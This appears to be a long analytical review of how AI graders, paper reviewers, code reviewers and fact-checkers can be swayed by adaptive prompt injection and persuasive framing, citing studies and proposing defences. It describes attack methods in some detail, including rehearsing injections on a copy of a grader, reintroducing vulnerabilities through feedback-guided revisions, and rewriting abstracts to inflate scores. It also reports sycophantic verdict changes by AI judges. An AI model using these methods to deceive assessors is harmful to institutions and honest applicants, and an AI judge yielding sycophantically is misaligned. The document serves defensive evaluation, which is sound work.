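Developers have little incentive to break their own defences, so tests by other teams are more informative. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first such tests. It gave attackers full access to the model and the defence, and they got past each of the eight defences more than half the time. A trained detector that had caught 61% of the original attacks caught 1% of the tailored ones with one agent and 10% with the other. On the agent built on Llama 3, tailored attacks succeeded far more often against the defended agent than ordinary attacks did against the undefended one, where only 9% succeeded. But the study used 100 test cases and two small models that were already dated, and very few attackers have such access to a commercial assessor.

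Adaptive attacks can work without full access to the target model. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacking model that could only send text to its target and read the replies. It learned from 100 examples of one question-answering task, and the researchers then tested it on 13 sets of tasks protected by eight defenses. None of the defenses both resisted it and kept the target model useful on harmless inputs.

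Results depend heavily on the attacker's strength. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences on a small Qwen model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a Llama model, it rose by only 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks beat PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign, which had looked strongest in the fixed tests, up to 50% of the time. Nasr and colleagues reached a much higher rate, 96%, against Meta-SecAlign. A buyer therefore learns little from the word "adaptive" alone, and a test report should also give the number of attempts and the feedback the attacker received.

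A stronger attacker can also expose weaknesses that earlier attacks no longer reveal. By autumn 2026, attacks reused from a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) then had groups of AI agents search for injections and share notes on what had worked. In each of 100 scenarios, the injection asked for a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's vital signs while booking a tutor. The strongest attackers found injections that worked even against the most resistant models. Leading open models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 showed very little resistance, which matters to universities that want to run a grader on their own computers.

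This test is more relevant to assessors than most agent tests because a model can't pass it by recognizing that an action is dangerous, and a request for a high mark doesn't look dangerous either. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the extra protections that Google puts around Gemini, so the deployed product may do better. They also found that every target became easier to attack as the attacking model became more capable, so an assessor can become less safe over time even if nobody changes it.

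One kind of defense, an ordinary program that checks the model's replies, did survive a long attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model's prompt under nine defenses. All the defenses that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4, which as a paper reviewer had mostly resisted a hidden request for praise, revealed every secret within ten rounds. The program, which checked each reply for the secrets before the user saw it, let none through in 15,000 attacks. This defense doesn't carry over to grading, because a program that can recognize a password in a reply still can't determine from a score of 9 whether the score is deserved.

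As of June 2026, nobody knew whether defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model would withstand a strong adaptive attack, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). The paper proposes a standard way to test this.

### A detector that passed its developers' test

PIShield, the probe that checks a model's activations for signs of an instruction, is a possible exception. Zou and colleagues gave an attacker full access to the probe and the models, and had it adjust the injected text to look harmless to the probe while still controlling the model's answer. PIShield missed 2% of these attacks on one set of short texts and none on three others, with 100 examples in each. Zou and colleagues suggest that the attacker's two aims conflict, because whatever makes an injection effective also makes it easier to detect.

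LLMail-Inject offers some support for this idea. The assistant tried to send an email in about 19% of the cases that a detector caught, but in only 4% of those that no detector caught. Participants who disguised an attack well enough to avoid detection often seem to have weakened it.

Still, the test of PIShield was fairly mild. Zou and colleagues attacked it with a standard program that makes calculations on a model's internals, using the default settings and 100 rounds of adjustment. Nasr and colleagues consider this type of attack unreliable and had more success with language-model search and human attackers, neither of which Zou and colleagues tried. In LLMail-Inject, 44% of the teams got past a similar probe.

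*RAISED* (2026), which presents a newer defense, reports a similar result more cautiously. Its developers ran PISmith against their model, and the attacks failed so consistently that the program had nothing to learn from. The paper does not treat this as evidence of robustness, since PISmith might just have got stuck, and it limits its claims to fixed attacks. PIShield's result calls for the same caution until an outside team has tried to break it with stronger methods.

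### Whether several detectors are harder to evade

Another reply is that an attacker who can evade one detector may not be able to evade several at once. If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are unrelated, all three will miss only 0.1%. The combined defenses in LLMail-Inject beat each individual defense by a wide margin.

Munirathinam tested adaptive attacks on the open-source detector prompt-shield. One component caught 19 of 20 ordinary attacks but none of the 20 that Munirathinam had reworded to avoid it. A second component caught all 20 ordinary attacks but none of the adapted ones. The complete system of 34 detectors caught all 20 attacks that the second component had missed, and 14 of them with its trained classifier switched off.

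The experiment's weakness is that its attacks were tailored to only one component. An adaptive attacker would also account for the other detectors, and the detectors' errors would then no longer be unrelated. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they stacked several detectors. Munirathinam also ran the system without its classifier on 30 business documents with paraphrased injections, and it missed eight even though nobody had tailored those attacks.

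Detectors that differ more would catch more attacks when combined, but they would also flag more honest authors because their false alarms would overlap less. In LLMail-Inject, the combined detectors flagged 10% of the Enron emails, with some false alarms falling on the same emails. If the detectors' mistakes had been unrelated, the combination would have flagged about 14%.

### One attempt or hundreds

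The best argument against applying these results directly to assessors is that most writers don't get many attempts. A student, for example, usually hands in an essay once. Successful searches by Nasr and colleagues typically needed between 13 and 110 attempts, depending on the model and the defense. The agents in the study by Kurakin and colleagues also tested one version of an injection after another until one worked or they ran out of attempts.

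The contest by Nasr and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often a single attempt succeeds. With marked text, 43.7% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fewer than 1% did against GPT-5 Mini. These figures include later attempts by people who had learned from earlier ones, so a first attempt would probably succeed less often. A single blind attempt therefore has little chance against a resistant model but is a serious risk against a weak one.

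But an author who submits once may have rehearsed many times. If a university announces which commercial model marks its essays and publishes the marking scheme, a student can set up the same grader at home and revise an injection until it works. Limits on official submissions don't affect this practice at all. Even if the student has to guess the model, the rehearsal may be worthwhile. The chance that the real submission works is roughly

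s × t

where s is the chance of finding an attack that works in rehearsal and t is the chance that it also works on the real assessor. If s is 90% and t is 50%, the student's single official attempt succeeds 45% of the time.

The value of t varies. Maloyan's attacks on judges transferred between open models a little over half the time, while attacks that RobustJudge found by searching with a model's internals transferred poorly. Abdelnabi and colleagues took attacks that contest participants had written for GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3 and replayed them on models that were not in the contest. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, 32% on Meta-SecAlign and about 23% on GPT-5. GPT-5 had failed at most 0.2% of the time on standard tests for agents, so the participants' attacks were far more effective than the usual templates, even on a model the participants had never tried.

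Attackers also get repeated attempts, without any rehearsal, in settings other than public rankings. A researcher can resubmit a rejected paper to another conference that uses the same AI reviewer. An applicant to fifty employers may face the same screening program fifty times, but can learn little from a rejection or an interview about which part of the CV was responsible.

### What attackers learn from explanations

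Some assessors explain exactly what is wrong with a submission. Software projects increasingly use AI agents to review proposed code changes, and a contributor can revise a rejected change and submit it again. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied contributors who want to get a security hole approved. They took 159 publicly known vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed and had an AI attacker propose code that reintroduced each one. After a rejection, the attacker fixed the problem the reviewer had named but kept some other way to exploit the code. An attack counted as successful only if the reviewer approved the change and a working test confirmed that the hole was still there.

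With Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer, 6.3% of the attacks succeeded in the first round and 20.8% by the fifth. Gong and colleagues then repeated the experiment with less feedback:

| Feedback to the attacker | Success within five rounds |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 11.9% |
| Verdict and location of the problem | 15.7% |
| Verdict, location and explanation | 20.8% |

The difference between each row and the next is small enough to be chance, but the difference between the first row and the last is statistically significant. Attackers with full feedback succeeded in every case where attackers with only the verdict did, and in 14 more.

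These attacks contain no instruction to the reviewer, and the attacker improves the code in one respect, so the result applies to more than prompt injection. For example, if an AI reviewer criticizes a paper for lacking a comparison, the author can add a weak one without fixing the main flaw.

Limiting the number of attempts would have helped more than hiding the explanations, since only 6.3% of attacks succeeded on the first try. But both measures also affect honest contributors. Gong and colleagues cite a study of 100 correctly rejected software patches, in which coding agents repaired 8% after a verdict alone and 21% after an explanation. They therefore recommend giving full feedback for ordinary faults, but withholding locations and explanations once a security problem appears. A university can't easily copy this, because students should learn from comments on their work and need reasons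 if they want to appeal. It could instead delay detailed comments until after the deadline, so that students can't use them to revise the same essay.

An operator can also treat repeated attempts as a warning. One component of prompt-shield records inputs that come close to triggering an alarm, and blocks later inputs from the same source more readily. In Munirathinam's test, the normal threshold was 0.7. After ten inputs from one source had scored 0.65, the system blocked an eleventh that scored 0.63, while an input with the same score from another source passed. This would work best where each person has a single verified account, as students do, because an attacker on an open website could spread the attempts over many accounts.

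Better checking can stop many attacks without rejecting honest contributions, but it can be more expensive. Gong and colleagues reran the 33 attacks that had fooled Sonnet 5 against other reviewers, again with five rounds of full feedback. Replacing Sonnet 5 with the stronger Claude Fable 5.1 stopped 18. Keeping Sonnet 5 but telling it to check whether each revision removed the underlying weakness stopped 23, and cost $52 for the whole set compared with $12 for the ordinary review. None of the reviewers rejected the developers' genuine repairs. These results probably overstate the benefit of the alternatives somewhat, because Gong and colleagues did not rerun the ordinary reviewer, which might have stopped some of the 33 attacks by chance on a second attempt.

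The most successful attackers combined changes to the code with persuasion. When Gong and colleagues also let the attacker rewrite the description of the change and reply to the reviewer's comments, the success rate against Sonnet 5 rose from 20.8% to 44.0%. In one case, the attacker repaired half of a fault and claimed that existing code handled the other half, and the reviewer accepted the claim without checking it. Rewriting only the description, without changing the faulty code, worked in 8.2% of cases against Sonnet 5 and 1.3% against GPT-5.5.

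## How far does persuasive framing alone shift a verdict?

Gong and colleagues found that rewriting only the description of a faulty code change rarely worked against the AI reviewers they tested. Other assessors were much easier to sway with wording, though wording is often hard to separate from substance.

Researchers first studied the problem on FEVER, a 2018 test set of short claims that Wikipedia can confirm or refute. In one early test, a team rewrote the claims in casual, conversational language, and Liu and colleagues report that one search tool's recall, the share of relevant documents it found, fell from 90% to 72.2%. Replacing a specific name with a general term also made evidence harder to find. Neither change is especially persuasive, but both showed that a fact-checker can fail on a claim it would have judged correctly in plainer words.

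### Fact-checkers

Leite and colleagues tested the effect of persuasion alone, using the 15 techniques that had passed their check. They trained three small models to label claims true or false and gave them the correct evidence, so that a failed search could not cause an error. The table shows the models' accuracy on FEVER.

| Wording of the claim | RoBERTa | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
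| Original | 94.3% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 91.2% | 86.7% | 87.6% |
| Random persuasion technique | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.0% |
| Most damaging technique for each claim | 16.4% | 12.7% | 15.0% |

A neutral paraphrase lowered performance by three or four percentage points, while a randomly chosen persuasion technique lowered it by up to 17.9. On FEVEROUS, a set of longer claims whose evidence includes tables, the randomly chosen technique lowered performance by 8.5 to 16.8 points.

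Some of these errors may have occurred because the rewriting changed the claim too much. In the researchers' own check, 90.2% of the rewrites for these 15 techniques kept their original label, 8.2% became too vague to verify, and about 1.6% changed to the opposite label. (The last figure is below 1.5% in the paper's text but 1.56% in its table.) Even if every failed rewrite caused an error, these rewrites would explain only about ten points of the 17.9-point drop.

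The worst-case figures are less reliable. If each rewrite has a 9.8% chance of failing the check, independently of the others, then the chance that a claim has at least one failed version among its 15 is

1 − 0.902¹⁵ ≈ 79%

An attacker who picks whichever version confuses the model most will probably pick many of these. Accuracy of 13% to 16% is therefore best treated as a worst case. It also requires an attacker who can query the checker about every version.

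The councillor in Eastmere would gain little from choosing a technique at random. When RoBERTa had evidence available, a random technique made it accept 7.0% of the false FEVER claims it had previously caught. It affected true claims far more, making RoBERTa reject 39.2% of them. One likely reason is that the models had only two labels, so they had to call a true claim true or false even when it had become hard to verify. A checker that could answer "not enough information" might make fewer such mistakes.

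The most effective technique was vagueness, such as replacing an exact number with a rough description. It got false claims past RoBERTa 38% of the time on FEVER and 15% on FEVEROUS. Emotionally loaded language worked only 4% and 3% of the time, and insults, expressions of doubt and changes of subject did no better. Vague wording also made evidence harder to find, cutting recall by an average of 54 points for keyword search and 44 points for search based on meaning.

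So the councillor would do better to write that opening hours had "grown enormously" than to dwell on how readers had suffered. But "grown enormously" is a weaker claim than "doubled", and a rise of a third might justify it. Leite and colleagues cite research in which vague claims also caused substantial disagreement among human fact-checkers.

A version of Llama not trained on these claims also fell, from 89.3% to 77.1%, so the weakness does not come from that training. All three models are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and it is not known whether a leading model would do as badly.

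### Graders

Mathematics is a stricter test because an appeal to the grader cannot change whether a calculation is correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write flawed solutions to problems from six collections, and people checked them. The researchers then added one of seven appeals to each solution and asked 14 LLM judges to score it from 0 to 5. The appeals were flattery, a plea for pity, a request to reward effort, a suggestion that the judge's own values favored the solution, and claims of majority support, expert approval or consistency with the judge's earlier decisions.

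Most of the gains were small. The appeal to consistency was the strongest, raising scores by an average of 3.55% when it worked, or about an eighth of a point on a score of 3.5. The largest rise in the detailed results for GPT-3.5 was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19. Some appeals sometimes lowered scores. Asking for pity raised the average score in only 7 of 24 combinations of judge and problem collection, and it lowered one of Qwen 2.5 72B's averages from 3.48 to 3.37.

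The scores without any persuasive appeal are a bigger concern. Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-3.5 gave these flawed solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5. Some partial credit may be fair, but GPT-3.5 already gave wrong answers high scores without flattery.

The newest of these judges, GPT-4.1 mini, came out in April 2025. Later models seem less responsive to such appeals. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports a bias rate of 43.6% for GPT-3.5 when an answer came with signs of majority support, compared with 19.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 15.1% for DeepSeek-R1. For appeals to authority, the rates were 28.2%, 3.1% and 10.6%, respectively. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 also date from early 2025, so none of these figures is a good estimate for a grader a university would choose today.

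### Paper reviewers

Scientific papers have no answer key, so wording has more influence. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded only the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers, about 3.5% of the text. Half of the papers came from a conference for AI-written research. A language model wrote new abstracts in three styles. One kept the original meaning, one was written from a summary of the paper, and one exaggerated the paper's contributions. An automated search kept the versions that an AI reviewer scored highest.

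The researchers compared eight reviews of each original paper with eight of the reworded one. They counted an attack as successful if the average score rose by an amount that had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, using a one-sided statistical test. About 38% of attacks succeeded when the researchers counted the best of the three styles. Three tries at a 5% test would produce at least one false success about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), so chance can't explain most of the successes.

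Successful rewrites raised scores by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4-mini. These averages exclude failed rewrites, so an author should expect a smaller gain. In the 898-paper test, a hidden sentence never got GPT-5.4-mini to raise a paper to an 8, yet rewrites did raise its scores, so a model that resists instructions can apparently still be swayed by wording.

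Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, although the experiments were unchanged. Better prose does not seem to explain the increases, since abstracts written from scratch were slightly less fluent than the originals by a perplexity measure, and the other two styles showed no obvious change.

The effect was weaker on 20 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, which are longer and have abstracts that make up less of the text. Writing a new abstract succeeded for 20% of them with Gemini 3 Flash and 5%, or one paper, with GPT-5.4-mini. One success in 20 is the number expected by chance at a 5% significance level.

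Changing more of the paper has a larger effect. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent revise the framing of a whole paper in response to an AI reviewer's comments. The agent could rewrite the introduction, discussion and account of earlier research, but could not change data, figures, equations or numerical results. The study's collection contained more than 500 recent preprints.

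| Reviewer | Average score before | Average score after | Papers that gained at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

On average across the three reviewers, 75.1% of papers gained at least a point, and the mean rise was 1.21 points. Edits that changed how the reviewer interpreted the work helped more often than edits that polished sentences or tidied tables. In one case, the reviewer first criticized a paper for using only two datasets, then listed them as a strength after the agent described them as complementary.

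Editing earned praise more easily than it removed criticism. The reviewers saw greater strengths after 86.1% of editing rounds, but their criticism became harsher after 31.6%. When a paper had a concrete gap, such as no test in realistic conditions, its score tended to level off between 5.0 and 5.5, so the science still had some effect on the scores.

### Plausible explanations

Deliberate persuasion may not be necessary to shift a verdict. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested models that judge answers to questions about images. The judge was given a medical scan, chart or photograph with a question and a proposed answer, and had to accept or reject the answer. The researchers kept everything the same except for an explanation that supported the answer. This was either a plain justification, step-by-step reasoning, or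 an argument built with one of 41 persuasion techniques.

When wrong answers came without an explanation, the 14 judges rejected an average of 42.4% of them. This fell to 29.7% with a plain justification, 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 29.9% with deliberate persuasion. Three language models also rated how rhetorical each explanation sounded. Across the 41 techniques, these ratings did not correlate with the effect on the judges. Threats cut the rejection rate by 15.2 points, and dense factual prose cut it by 14.4.

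The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, with the average falling from 23.3% to 12.6% when they read a plain justification. Signal detection theory, a method for analyzing decisions made under uncertainty, separates two possible changes. A judge may get better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it may simply become more willing to accept any answer. With W as the share of wrong answers rejected and R as the share of right answers rejected,

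discrimination = z(W) − z(R)

criterion = ½ × [z(W) + z(R)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, and a lower criterion means a judge accepts answers more readily. With the average rates above, discrimination changes little, from 0.54 to 0.61, while the criterion falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The explanations mostly made the judges more lenient. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the extra correct answers they accepted nearly offset the extra wrong ones, so this leniency can go unnoticed.

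Generic text in the form of an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation from a different question made them much stricter, so they were responding to support for the particular answer. Persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77% even on easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time on their own.

Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers in the main test when they read explanations, though Luna was misled on a separate set of images.

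These explanations go beyond framing because a specific defense of a wrong answer usually has to misdescribe the image. They are closer to a student inventing a reason than to one stating the facts attractively. The experiment is still relevant to graders, since students often explain wrong answers in good faith.

### Competing legal arguments

Fair procedure requires judges to hear both sides and stay open to changing their minds, but the better advocate should not win regardless of the merits of the case. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied this tension using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Human judges had disagreed in every case, so neither outcome was clearly wrong. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 judge set-ups decided the cases. Some of these set-ups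 used the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

Because each advocate argued for randomly assigned sides, an advocate should win half the time if only the case matters. Suttle and Lillis measure a judge's persuadability as

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the result is 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the more successful one won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge.

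The table gives results for five of the judges. The first column shows how often the better advocate won in the most uneven pairing. The next shows how often the verdict changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides. For the last column, the judge first decided without any arguments, then read one argument for the opposite result.

| Judge | Better advocate won | Verdict changed with order | Changed after a one-sided argument |
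|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano seems the least persuadable judge in the first column, but its verdicts also depended most on the order. It was probably swayed little by the better advocate only because it could not distinguish good arguments from bad. A low persuadability score therefore doesn't prove good judgment, and a buyer should look at all three columns.

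Content mattered as well as style. Suttle and Lillis had an advocate model argue against a copy of itself that had also seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Most of these differences were not individually significant, but it would be unlikely to come out ahead in all eight by chance.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 55% of the time when it was shown that decision followed by the opposing argument as a user's reply, compared with 11% when it read the argument afresh. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. A university that lets students appeal an AI's marks would do better to start a new assessment than to let them argue with the grader in the same conversation.

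### Framing, editing and legitimate argument

An obvious test for unfair framing is whether it changes the machine's opinion but not an expert's. Li and colleagues put this into mathematical form. If f is the AI reviewer's score and V is the paper's value to careful human reviewers, a manipulative rewrite x′ of a paper x satisfies

f(x′) is well above f(x), while |V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε

where ε allows for normal variation among human reviewers. The definition is sensible, but applying it requires a measurement of V. The researchers instead restricted the changes to the abstract, on the assumption that this leaves a paper's scientific merit intact. That is reasonable for the soundness of an experiment, but less so for presentation, since a reader can benefit from a better abstract.

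Experts may not agree on V either. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than chance. Like the AI judges, both graduates preferred GPT-5.1's arguments most often, but the AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last and neither graduate did. The AI judges were probably responding to something that people do not value, but two annotators are too few to show what it was.

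Yang and colleagues also tested ordinary editing on a subset of papers, using an agent that revised each paper repeatedly but had no instructions to game the reviewer. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's scores by 0.90 points, compared with 1.53 for the full attack, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.55, compared with 1.02. An author who asks an AI assistant to improve a paper, with no intent to manipulate the reviewer, could therefore get more than half the score increase of a deliberate attack.

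In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a paper and its AI review and asked for a new version of the paper. This single rewrite raised scores by 0.45 points on average. Such rewrites break no current conference policy, and ICML explicitly lets authors use language models to help with writing. A rule against them would have to treat two authors differently for making the same edits with different motives. Baumann and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems should not write reviews at all.

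A rule against false statements is easier to enforce than a rule about motive. A reviewer can compare an exaggerated abstract with the paper's results section, so a conference could penalize the exaggeration as a misstatement. Rewrites also alter facts more often than they may seem to. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), a language model restated 191,817 claims in several styles, and an automatic check tested whether each version still made the same main assertion. Versions in an authoritative tone passed 97.2% of the time. Versions that appealed to consensus passed only 80.8% of the time, since saying that everyone agrees with a claim easily turns it into a claim about what everyone thinks.

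This line would not catch a writer who says only true things and plays down the unfavorable ones. *JANUS* (2026), which measures slant in AI-written text, compares each sentence with a neutral statement of the same fact. A model gives 1 if the sentence makes the writer's cause look better than the neutral version, −1 if it makes it look worse, and 0 otherwise. A calmly worded sentence that softens bad news therefore scores 1, as does an excited one about good news. The method needs a list of facts to compare against. A fact-checker could take these from the library's timetables, but a grader of literature essays would not have such a list.

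### Detectors that look for rhetoric

These results suggest that persuasion is hard to screen out by its style. In the image test, how rhetorical an explanation sounded was unrelated to how much it misled. In the fact-checking test, loaded language did almost no harm, and the most damaging technique was vagueness, which can sound neutral or even cautious. A detector trained to recognize propaganda would miss much of the effective persuasion and flag sincere authors who write with feeling. A perplexity filter would do little better, because the reworded abstracts were about as fluent as the originals.

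Checking the assessor's output may work better. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, found that reviews of papers with manipulated abstracts had higher perplexity than normal reviews, and suggests using this as a warning sign. But an unusual paper may also produce a high-perplexity review, so a conference would first have to measure how often this check flags honest submissions.

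### Warnings, neutral restatements and fixed criteria

The easiest remedy is to warn the assessor, but warnings only partly reduced the effect of the appeals that Hwang and colleagues added to mathematics solutions. Cai and colleagues tried five changes to the prompt on ten judges facing persuasive explanations. Telling the judge to decide conservatively worked best, increasing rejections of wrong answers by 25%. Having it answer the question before judging increased them by 13%. The judges still accepted more correct answers than they had without explanations, so the added caution did not make them too strict overall.

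The results varied too much between models to support a general recommendation. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate by 22.7 points, which put it above the model's rate without explanations, but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's rate by one point. Answering first also makes sense only where there is a definite answer.

Another approach is to restate the text neutrally before judging it. Kaneko found that paraphrasing submissions before review partly undid the effect of manipulated abstracts. For short claims, *Understanding before verifying* (2026) describes a program that checks whether a cited source supports a sentence. A language model first rewrites the sentence to make each separate statement in it visible. In the councillor's post, this would separate the claim about doubled hours from the remark about neglected readers, so the checker could search for evidence about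 the hours alone. The program is designed to be accurate on ordinary citations, so its value against deliberate persuasion is unproven.

Restatement can't recover what an author has left out. If the councillor writes only that hours have grown enormously, a neutral version can't include the fact that they doubled. The restating model also reads the slanted text, and may carry the slant into its own version. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) addresses this problem in criminal cases, where models tend to treat the prosecution's account as neutral fact. It describes extracting facts in a fixed format as fragile by itself, and adds a second role in which the same model argues for the defense before the verdict.

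Presenting both sides should help most with judges that give way to any one-sided argument, as Qwen3-32B did in 93% of cases. But the verdict may then depend on which advocate is better and which goes first. An operator could have the same model write both sides' arguments, run each case in both orders, and send it to a person if the two verdicts differ. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, about one case in six would have gone to a person.

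Giving AI assessors fixed but broad criteria has not been enough to stop framing from shifting their verdicts. Yang and colleagues gave their AI reviewers the complete official guidelines from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and the reframed papers still received higher scores. Li and colleagues tried review prompts that ranged from no guidance to elaborate instructions, and abstracts written to exploit one prompt often worked on another. A criterion such as soundness leaves the model to form an overall impression, which the framing shapes. Cai and colleagues found that explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers when judges used numerical scales or had to give reasons first.

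Narrower criteria may hold up better against persuasive framing. A reviewer that must report the number of datasets is less likely to be swayed, because describing two datasets as complementary doesn't change the count. The ceiling that Yang and colleagues found for papers with concrete gaps also suggests this. Good evidence plays the same role for fact-checkers. When RoBERTa had to judge FEVER claims without any evidence, a random persuasion technique got 30.6% of the false claims past it, more than four times the rate with evidence.

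Narrow questions can't measure originality or importance, which often decide whether a conference accepts a paper. To assess these, the conference could score each paper twice, once in full and once with only its methods and results. A large gap between the scores would identify papers whose rating depends heavily on framing. Some would be honest papers whose importance is hard to see without the introduction, so the gap would be a reason for a person to read the paper closely, not to reject it.
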